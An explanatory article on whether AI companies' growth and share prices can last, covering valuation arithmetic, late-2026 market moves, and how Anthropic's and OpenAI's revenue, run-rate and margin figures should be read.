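# Can AI companies' growth and share prices last? How to judge the figures and the claim that mature technology companies must keep growing like young ones

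## What a share price says about future growth

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profit, so its price depends less on what the company earned last year than on what investors expect it to earn over the next decade or two. Those expectations have been very high for companies that develop artificial intelligence or supply its chips and computing power. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, a set of lecture slides from August 2026, put the combined value of seven US companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) at $23.7 trillion. The same seven accounted for 45% of the rise in the value of all US shares between 2022 and 2025. In the autumn of 2026, US share prices fell for nearly two months before partly recovering. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) that the main cause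 of the fall was doubt that AI would produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment in it.

Can AI companies' growth and the share prices based on it last? Does the need to defend such prices drive what mature companies, meaning those whose main markets are largely filled, spend on AI and say about it? The answers to both questions depend on the arithmetic that links a share's price to the growth its buyers expect.

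### The companies and the money that links them

AI developers build AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, while OpenAI is still private.

The large cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, own data centres and rent out computing power. Meta belongs with them because it builds data centres on the same scale, though for its own products. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave only rent out computing power. CoreWeave buys AI chips and sells access to them over the cloud, according to the Associated Press article *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). These companies overlap with the AI developers, since Alphabet also builds its own models through Google DeepMind.

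Nvidia leads the chip makers, ahead of Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices. It designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, says in *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes* that this lets Nvidia move faster. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026).

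Consumers and businesses pay AI developers for subscriptions and for use of their models, and investors fund the costs that those payments do not yet cover. The developers spend much of this money renting computing power from cloud companies. The cloud companies buy chips, servers, buildings and electricity, and Nvidia pays TSMC to make the chips. Meta instead buys chips for its own data centres and hopes to earn the money back from its own users and advertisers. Some of a chip maker's revenue today may therefore depend on a cloud company's guess about what an AI developer will pay in later years.

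Share prices reflect these links. On 4 December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Oracle slid to its lowest price in more than three years and that chip and data-centre shares also sank. CoreWeave was down 12% with an hour of trading left. Other news could also have lowered share prices that day, as Nvidia was reported to be likely to delay a quarterly filing and US employment figures were unexpectedly weak.

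### Price, profit and cash

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia's market value had fallen below $4 trillion by 12 November 2026, almost level with Microsoft's (Ehsan, 2026, *Nvidia Is Back Below $4 Trillion, and Microsoft Just Passed It*).

Profit is a year's revenue minus the costs that accounting rules assign to that year. Market value divided by profit gives the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E. At a P/E of 20, buyers pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. Analysts use either the past year's profit or their forecast for the next twelve months. The ratio based on the forecast, called the forward P/E, is lower for a growing company and only as reliable as the forecast.

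During a building boom, a company can report rising profit while its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets, shrinks or turns negative. Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a data centre that it expects to use for ten years. Its accountants spread the cost over the ten years as a yearly charge called depreciation, which reduces profit by $1 billion a year. Free cash flow falls by the full $10 billion in the year of payment.

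The remaining input is the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require. At 9% a year, $1 grows to $2.37 in ten years, so a dollar due in ten years is worth about 42 cents now. Damodaran (2026), in *Data Update 5 for 2026*, treats the rate as an opportunity cost, the return investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. He calculated it for 48,156 listed companies and found that 80% of those in the United States had rates between 5.26% and 9.88%, so 9% is towards the top of the normal range. For a small, newly listed AI company with worldwide operations, he would start at 11.66% and lower the rate towards 8.65% as the company matured.

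Those estimates date from the start of 2026, when long-term US interest rates were around 4%. By 4 December the government was paying 5.01% on ten-year bonds. If investors can get 5% at little risk, they will presumably want a higher return from shares than they did in January. The Associated Press describes interest rates and profits as the two main influences on share prices, and both appear in the formula below.

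### How growth enters the price

Take a company whose profit, and whose payments to shareholders, grow at one steady rate for ever. An investor buys the whole company, collects one year's payment and sells. Everything about the company is now larger by the growth rate, including its price. For the investor to earn exactly the cost of capital, this must hold:

price × (1 + cost of capital) = next year's payment + price × (1 + growth)

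Subtracting price × (1 + growth) from both sides leaves price × (cost of capital − growth) = next year's payment. Dividing by next year's profit then gives the steady-growth formula:

**P/E = (share of profit paid out) / (cost of capital − growth)**

Damodaran derives the same result in his lecture notes, with an extra factor of (1 + growth) because he divides by the past year's profit. Where a company pays out less than it could afford, he replaces the dividend with the free cash flow available to shareholders. Strictly, the formula should use the return that shareholders alone require. For a company without debt, as assumed here, that equals the cost of capital.

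The share paid out depends on growth as well. A company that wants to grow has to keep some of its profit and invest it. If it keeps $10 of every $100 and earns 30% a year on the new investment, next year's profit is $3 higher, which is growth of 3%. Growth therefore equals the share kept multiplied by the return on new investment, and so:

**share paid out = 1 − growth / return on new investment**

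Faster growth raises the P/E by narrowing the gap between the cost of capital and the growth rate, but lowers it by leaving less to pay shareholders. The two effects cancel when the return on new investment equals the cost of capital. If that return and the cost of capital are both 9%, the P/E is 11.1 whether the company grows 0%, 3% or 6% a year. Growth makes a share more valuable only if the new investment earns more than investors could get elsewhere, so a company can double its revenue by building data centres without adding to its value.

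### Two companies with the same profit

Imagine two companies that will each make $10 billion next year. Both have a 9% cost of capital and earn 30% on new investment.

The slow company grows 3% a year forever, as a mature company in a growing economy might. It pays out 90% of its profit, so by the formula it is worth 0.90 / (0.09 − 0.03) = 15 times its profit, or $150 billion.

The fast company grows 15% a year for ten years, counting the coming year as the first, and 3% a year after that. The steady-growth formula doesn't work at 15%, because growth above the cost of capital makes the denominator negative. No company could grow that fast forever without outgrowing the economy, so the two periods are valued separately. During the fast decade the company pays out half its profit (1 − 0.15/0.30), and those payments are worth $59 billion today. Its profit reaches $35 billion in the tenth year.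 It is a slow company from then on, worth $544 billion in year ten by the steady-growth formula, or $230 billion in today's money. The total is $289 billion, or 29 times next year's profit.

| | Slow company | Fast company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit next year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit in year ten | $13 billion | $35 billion |
| Share of profit paid out | 90% | 50% for ten years, then 90% |
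| Value today of payments in years 1–10 | $65 billion | $59 billion |
| Value today of all later payments | $85 billion | $230 billion |
| Market value | $150 billion | $289 billion |
| P/E on next year's profit | 15 | 29 |

The fast company's owners receive slightly less in the first ten years than the slow company's owners, so everything extra they paid for arrives after year ten. In a similar example in Damodaran's notes, a company that grows 25% a year for five years and 8% a year after that, with a required return of 11.5%, is valued at 28.75 times current profit. Only about 1.4 of that 28.75 comes from payments during the five fast years.

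Now suppose investors stop expecting a decade of fast growth and value the fast company like the slow one. Its market value drops 48%, from $289 billion to $150 billion, even though next year's profit is still $10 billion. If investors still expect five fast years instead of ten, the value falls 30%, to about $201 billion. The fast company is also more sensitive to interest rates, because more of its value lies far in the future. A rise in the cost of capital from 9% to 10% takes 14% off the slow company's value and 18% off the fast company's.

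Shares priced like the fast company's are called growth stocks. If a mature company's shares still carry such a price, its managers could run the existing business well and still see half its market value disappear because investors had concluded that the business was mature. This risk gives managers a motive to find, or at least announce, a new source of growth. Showing whether they act on that motive requires evidence beyond the arithmetic.

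### Prices in late 2026

A share price is the product of forecast profit per share and the forward P/E, and in practice both change at the same time. Between the start of 2026 and 21 October, expected profit for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, rose 31% while the forward P/E fell 13.5%. Together these changes (1.31 × 0.865) give the 13.3% rise in the index reported in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). Share prices rose even though investors paid less for each dollar of expected profit. The Irish Times' *Big tech is getting bigger, but its valuations are shrinking* (2026) reports the same pattern at the largest technology companies, where earnings had grown faster than share prices.

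The change was largest in the index's technology sector. Its forward P/E fell from 32 at the market's high point in October 2025 to about 17 in early November 2026, according to figures from Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Wealth, reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜”* (2026). On the assumptions of the two-company example, a P/E of 32 corresponds to eleven or twelve years of 15% growth, and a P/E of 17 to about three. *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026), from 24/7 Wall St., puts the whole index at 17.7 on 5 November, below its ten-year average of 19.1. Technology shares were cheaper than the index on this measure for the first time since 2017. The sector includes Nvidia and Microsoft but not Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, which the index's compilers put in other sectors.

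Lerner read the low ratio as a sign that prices already reflected a lot of bad news, but it could also mean that investors did not believe the profit forecasts. The P/E alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Analysts had raised their technology profit forecasts by about 17% in three months, and Lerner and a colleague wrote in a note quoted by EconoTimes that "the key risk is earnings estimates". A chip maker's shares can look cheap against next year's forecast profit during a building boom and turn out to have been expensive if its customers then cut their orders.

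In November prices fell much as they do in the example. The index's chip shares had lost 28.1% for the month by the 22nd, yet analysts' profit forecasts stayed high. The market strategist Yardeni (2026) concluded in *US Sectors Call* that falling P/Es had driven the sell-off more than changes in expected profit. Nvidia's shares nearly halved from their record of 6 October, then recovered to about 34% below it by 1 December. Part of that swing was due instead to questions about whether its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had let advanced chips reach China in breach of export controls.

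The P/E has no meaning for a company that makes a loss, such as CoreWeave, which lost $626 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2.575 billion. Investors in such companies often use the price-to-sales ratio instead, which is market value divided by a year's revenue, but it doesn't show how much of that revenue will ever become profit. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* says that revenue growth of 80% last year comes nowhere near justifying a purchase of Anthropic's shares regardless of their price. It recommends working backwards from the market value to the revenue and profit margin that would justify it. Any such calculation has to start from the company's current revenue, and for AI developers even that figure needs careful reading.

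## Reading an AI company's revenue figures

In the autumn of 2026, press reports gave OpenAI's yearly revenue as $70 billion and then as $50 billion, while multiplying its latest quarter by four gave $40 billion. All three figures could be right, because they cover different periods and treat sales through partners differently. Before using such a figure, a reader needs to know which period's revenue the company scaled up to a full year, whether the total includes money that a cloud company keeps, how few customers the revenue comes from, and whether another company has counted the same money.

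### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is the amount a company records for a past period, under accounting rules, for the service it delivered in that period. A customer who pays $240 in January for a year's subscription adds $20 to recognised revenue each month. Listed US companies report this figure every quarter under generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP.

Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, scales up recent sales to a full year. No accounting rule defines it. Companies usually start from recent revenue but sometimes from recent bookings, meaning orders customers have placed (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). The starting period can be a quarter, a month or a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

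A company's run-rate can differ considerably from its quarterly revenue multiplied by four, as OpenAI's did in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI told investors that its revenue that quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year. But documents that OpenAI gave its backers put the run-rate close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, which cites the Financial Times.

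Growth within the quarter explains most of the gap. If sales rose steadily at 50% a quarter, OpenAI would have taken in about $2.9 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $3.8 billion in September. September's sales multiplied by twelve come to $45.5 billion, and the pace on the last day of the quarter would be nearly $49 billion a year. Rounding or OpenAI's definition could account for the rest. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes that definition as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of customers' usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation.

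Anthropic publishes the formula for its revenue run rate. According to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies a month's subscription fees by 12 and adds the two. The result was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews described the same formula in May, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, so Anthropic's spring and autumn figures are probably comparable.

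Multiplying by 13 magnifies small changes. Ehsan calculates that the run-rate rose by $10 billion in October. If the whole increase came from usage, customers spent only about $770 million more in the latest 28 days than in the 28 days to the end of September. A busy month or a quiet holiday period can therefore move the figure by billions. Anthropic warns that the figure is not a forecast and that nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The total can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage rules.

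Recognised revenue is more reliable, but for a company growing this fast it is soon out of date. *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026) puts the company's recognised revenue over the four quarters to September at about $35.3 billion, which is less than half its October run-rate. A market value of $1.5 trillion is about 43 times that revenue and under 19 times the run-rate. Four times the latest quarter's revenue, or about $68 billion for Anthropic, is a reasonable compromise because it uses recognised revenue and is at most a few months old.

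### Sales through cloud companies

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company's platform instead of directly from the developer, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. A developer that reports gross revenue counts everything the customer paid and lists the cloud company's share as an expense, while one that reports net revenue counts only its own share.

Anthropic books sales through cloud platforms gross, while OpenAI books only its share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic can record the full $100, the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). GAAP allows both treatments. A developer books the full amount if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product,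 and only its share if it is an agent for someone else. McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets.

The choice between gross and net reporting doesn't change profit. Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of the $100 and the developer's other costs are $50. The developer earns $30 either way, but its revenue is $100 under the gross method and $80 under the net method. A valuation of ten times gross revenue is therefore 12.5 times net revenue. Comparing price-to-sales ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI requires first converting one company's revenue to the other's method.

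OpenAI attempted the conversion itself. According to Mills, the $70 billion in September's press reports came from a figure that OpenAI had "grossed up" for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that when the lower number came out in October, some people took it as an admission that AI developers' businesses were weaker than their leaders had claimed. If Mills's sources are right, the change of method accounts for the whole $20 billion difference, and OpenAI had lost no sales.

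Converting Anthropic's revenue to a net basis makes much less difference. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that this would lower the figure by about 6% to 10%. That would reduce Anthropic's run-rate at the end of September from about $71 billion to between $64 billion and $67 billion.

| Run-rate at the end of September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | $71 billion | about $70 billion |
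| Net | $64–67 billion | about $50 billion |

The two companies were level on gross revenue, but Anthropic led by at least $14 billion on net revenue. Gross revenue better measures how much customers spend on each company's models, while net revenue measures how much the developer receives to pay for its computing and staff.

Grossing up adds 40% to OpenAI's number, while netting takes no more than 10% off Anthropic's. This may be because OpenAI's partners keep a much larger part of each sale or handle more of its business. The definition of a partner may differ too, since a person familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC that the higher OpenAI figure counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies like Nvidia. Both conversions rest on unnamed sources, so the table's bottom-left and top-right figures are the least certain.

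### How many customers the revenue depends on

Five customers supply 25% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public (Damodaran, 2026, *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*). Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that share, the five customers would account for about $4.1 billion, or an average of about $800 million each. Losing one customer of that average size would reduce revenue by about 5%.

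The rest of the customer base has broadened quickly. In September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950 a year before. More than 1,900 had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These counts cover a full year of revenue, so they can include customers who have since cut their spending or left.

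Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This ratio compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, and companies vary in whom they include. Anthropic booked $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter a year later. If the ratio held for all its customers, those it had in the earlier quarter would have supplied roughly $12.4 billion of the later quarter's revenue, or nearly three-quarters.

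Such growth costs little in marketing, but it could reverse quickly. Customers who pay by use can lower their bills without cancelling anything. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic has promised to buy computing power for years. Anthropic answers that companies come to rely on Claude too heavily to abandon it. Damodaran thinks this hasn't been fully tested and that companies might cut spending on AI agents in a recession.

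As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish customer counts like these. Its president said in November that most of its revenue now comes from businesses, so although it became known for a consumer chatbot, it increasingly depends on the same kind of buyer as Anthropic. Its advertising business had a run-rate of only $1 billion in August.

### Money that several companies count

Adding up the revenue of every company in the AI business gives a total much larger than what users spend, even if each company's accounts are correct. Suppose a law firm pays a software company $100 for an assistant that runs on Claude. The software company pays Anthropic $60 for the model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $30 for computing power. Together the three sellers report $190 of revenue, although the law firm spent $100.

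*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and also sell it the computing power that the models run on. This makes the overlap large in practice. Nvidia's chip sales can't simply be added to the total either. They overlap with cloud companies' revenue and belong to different periods, because a cloud company may buy chips this year to earn revenue over several later years.

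The research newsletter Exponential View estimated that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run-rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. The estimate is reported in *An update on AI’s most important number* by You and Bye (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI. By late August the total was approaching $200 billion, of which OpenAI and Anthropic together made up just over half, at $105 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion when Epoch AI last had figures, some of which dated from late 2025. Because the estimate covers what people pay for generative AI, it presumably leaves out money that AI earns indirectly, such as Meta's extra advertising sales from better-targeted advertisements.

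The cloud companies' results are much harder to use. Revenue at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, and Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%, according to Ehsan. Both figures combine the computing power that AI developers rent with ordinary business such as storing files and running databases, so neither measures AI revenue alone. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic, and Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from that company.

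Anthropic's accounts set a rough ceiling for that missing figure. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by about $12.9 billion over the year to the third quarter. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers in that quarter was $9.9 billion, according to Shao. If net booking would take 6% to 10% off Anthropic's revenue, the cloud companies' cut of its sales came to at most another $1.7 billion. Even if Amazon had received both amounts in full, more than $1 billion of its growth would have come from elsewhere. Amazon's actual share must be well below that ceiling, since Anthropic also buys from Google and Microsoft. But the calculation can't show how much of the remaining growth came from AI.

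### The record from 2023 to November 2026

The figures for Anthropic's recognised revenue come from its prospectus, which gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The quarterly figures for 2026 come from the company's later filings, and auditors have not checked them. OpenAI's figures come from what it told investors. The combined run-rates up to August come from You and Bye.

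All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. A dagger (†) marks a figure calculated from the others. Run-rates are for the end of the period unless the table gives a month.

| Period | Anthropic, recognised | Anthropic, run-rate | OpenAI, recognised | OpenAI, run-rate | Combined run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | – | – | – | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 1 | – | 5.5† | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 9 | – | 21† | 30 |
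| January–March 2026 | 4.7† | 14 (February) | – | – | 55 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 47 (May) | 6.7† | – | – |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 65 (July), 71 (September) | 10 | 40 (August), 50 (September) | 105 (August), 121† (September) |
| October–November 2026 | – | 81 (October) | – | 50 (November) | 131† |

Epoch AI builds its series from company statements and press reports, and warns that the dates and amounts may be inaccurate. The combined column also adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. The August total would be about $100 billion if both companies' revenue were counted net. It would be about $120 billion if both were counted gross, assuming the ratio of OpenAI's partner sales to its own revenue was the same as in September.

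Errors of that size hardly affect the trend. The combined run-rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Between January and August 2026 it rose from $30 billion to $105 billion, a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 in a year.

Forecasts of Anthropic's growth were too low. Epoch AI had earlier projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at a run-rate of about $43 billion, but Anthropic had already passed $47 billion in May. Press reports that Epoch AI cited at the time suggested that Anthropic expected to grow fourfold at most in 2026. By the end of October, its run-rate was nine times its January level.

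### Slower growth at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most recent figures are weaker. With OpenAI flat after September, the combined run-rate rose about 25% from August to November, from $105 billion to $131 billion. At that pace it would multiply by roughly 2.4 to 3.8 in a year, depending on whether the August figure is for the start or the end of the month. Growth in 2024 was within that range.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's recognised revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after rising about 144% in the second. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Damodaran says growth also slowed because OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and some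 businesses moved to cheaper open-source models. A shortage of capacity is less worrying for investors than a loss of customers, because new data centres can relieve it.

The run-rates suggest that the slowdown came late in the quarter. Steady growth of 47% would have produced a September run-rate of about $77 billion, but the actual figure was $71 billion. Anthropic's run-rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, so it grew only about 9% in August and September together. It then grew 14% in October. Two slow months followed by one fast month don't establish a new trend in either direction, particularly when each figure is based on 28 days of usage. Anthropic has warned investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Companies selling shares routinely give such warnings, so this one adds little to the figures.

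OpenAI's growth appears to have stopped. Its run-rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal report of 4 December described by Forlini. A 20% shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. Reaching that from $50 billion in two months would have required growth of about 40% a quarter, only a little slower than in the third quarter. That target was ambitious, but a flat run-rate is far below even a much more cautious one.

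The Journal's anonymous sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and said that customers had not increased their spending. Google and Amazon also released well-received models, but only around the start of December, too late to explain much of what happened in October and November. Lower prices may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter. After such cuts, customers could be using its models more while paying no more in total. Readers cannot tell from a run-rate in dollars whether this happened, and OpenAI has not published the usage figures they would need.

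OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. It told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that it was expanding in cybersecurity and that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The growth in business customers' spending is the most substantial point, but it came before the reported stall. Advertising is still too small to make up the shortfall, since even doubling from August's $1 billion would have added only 2% to OpenAI's run-rate. The company did not give Forlini a different figure for November.

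You and Bye had raised the possibility of such a pause in August, before quarterly results showed either slowdown. They suggested that the surge of 2026 might be temporary and due to coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, which became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had produced a similar jump for OpenAI, which reportedly made $28 million in 2022, reached a run-rate of $1 billion in 2023 and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. On this view, revenue rises in steps as models become good enough for new kinds of work, and a flat quarter could mean either that another step is coming or that the steps have ended.

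OpenAI's next quarterly result will probably look better than its recent sales. If the run-rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though sales have not grown since September. The stall would not appear in recognised revenue until the first quarter of 2027.

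## Checking whether the revenue can become profit

An AI developer pays for computing power to train a model, then pays a small amount more each time a customer uses it. Training adjusts the model's internal settings using huge amounts of data, and ends before the model earns anything. The developer also pays researchers, engineers and sales staff, partly in cash and partly in its own shares. Cloud companies that resell its models keep part of those sales.

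Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Operating margin is the percentage left after all the costs of running the business, including training and research. So a developer with a high gross margin can still lose money, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

### Where Anthropic's revenue went

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion that quarter and operating costs of $17.5 billion. Those costs included $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, equal to 58% of revenue. Tomasz Tunguz, founder of the investment firm Theory Ventures, told Shao that the company's implied gross margin was 85%. Palazzolo's article *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has the same figure in its headline. At that margin, serving customers cost about $2.5 billion. The other $7.3 billion or so of the computing bill went mainly on training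 and research.

| Cost, July–September 2026 | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | $15 |
| Other computing, mainly training and research | $43 |
| Cash pay, sales, cloud companies' share and other costs | $27 |
| Share-based pay | $6 |
| Non-cash charitable contributions | $12 |
| **Total** | **$103** |

The 85% gross margin depends partly on where Anthropic records the cloud companies' share of its sales. Anthropic counts that money as a sales and marketing expense rather than a cost of serving customers, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the cloud companies keep 6% to 10% of revenue, as the estimate in the previous section suggests, counting their share as a cost of serving customers would lower the gross margin to between 75% and 79%.

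Dividing revenue by all computing costs is a cruder measure, but it avoids having to decide which costs count as serving customers. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic brought in about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Few companies improve that fast, but the figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, the latest available, according to the research firm Sacra.

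### Adjusted profit and the $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported an operating margin of −3% for the third quarter and an adjusted margin of 15%. The adjusted figure leaves out $1.07 billion of share-based pay and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Adding both back turns an operating loss of $567 million into a profit of $2.46 billion.

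Leaving out the contributions makes sense if they will not recur on that scale. Most came from a programme that matches employees' donations. Share-based pay is a regular cost of employing people. It uses no cash, but each new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, and staff would presumably want more cash if the shares stopped. Counting share-based pay but not the contributions gives an operating margin of about 8%.

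The net loss, which also includes gains and losses on financing, is far larger and is a much less useful measure of the business. Anthropic lost about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of this came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's market value soared, the notes became worth more, and the company recorded the increase as a loss. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's value rises fivefold, the notes are worth $5 billion and the company records a $4 billion loss, although it has paid out nothing.

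Converting the notes does hurt other shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company. An investor should include the extra shares when calculating market value and ignore the charge when judging the business. A further $21.9 billion charge of this kind accounts for most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

Even specialists can misread these figures. *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) subtracts a $72 billion conversion charge from the first-half loss and calls the remaining $8 billion an operating loss. But *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) puts the operating loss at a little over $700 million, so most of the $8 billion must also come from outside the company's operations.

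Cash flow looks better than either kind of loss. According to Tully, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half and it spent $482 million on long-lived assets, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Interest on money raised from investors may have supplied up to $1.1 billion of that. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Anthropic's capital spending was low because suppliers bought most of the data-centre equipment, and the cash figures do not yet include what it has committed to pay them in later years.

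### Why Anthropic's margin fell

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third because computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and the contributions, grew by less than 25%.

Shao reports that Anthropic usually orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead and buys short-term capacity when customers or researchers need more. Short-term capacity made up about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill, and the company says it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost $4.2 billion under long-term contracts, the margin would have stayed at 19%. A short-term premium of about a fifth would therefore account for the whole fall, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible.

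Lower prices probably contributed too. With the same usage but without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, the adjusted margin would have been about 17%. The distinction between lower prices and a shortage of capacity matters for later years, because new data centres can end a shortage but can't stop competitors from cutting prices.

The second quarter was also an unusually good starting point. SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic at a full rate of $1.25 billion a month, charged it a reduced rate in May and June, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. If Anthropic recorded the cost as SpaceX billed it, a discount of about 40% in those two months would account for all of the quarter's $974 million operating profit.

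### OpenAI's losses

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives their figures as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and close to half of its spending went to Microsoft. About $39 billion of its $60.4 billion net loss came from outside its operations, as did most of Anthropic's net loss.

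Comparing these accounts with Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would be unfair to OpenAI, since Anthropic also lost money in 2025. In the last quarter of that year, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, before paying staff. Its finances improved in 2026 because revenue grew much faster than costs. OpenAI's revenue also grew in 2026, but it does not publish quarterly accounts that would show whether its losses narrowed.

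The data company PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, far below Anthropic's 85%. Free users help explain the gap. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion serving 910 million free users, and counts this against the gross margin. If the 33% and the $2.9 billion both apply to 2025 revenue, the margin on paying customers alone would be about 55%. OpenAI could earn income from free users through advertising, but its advertising revenue is still small.

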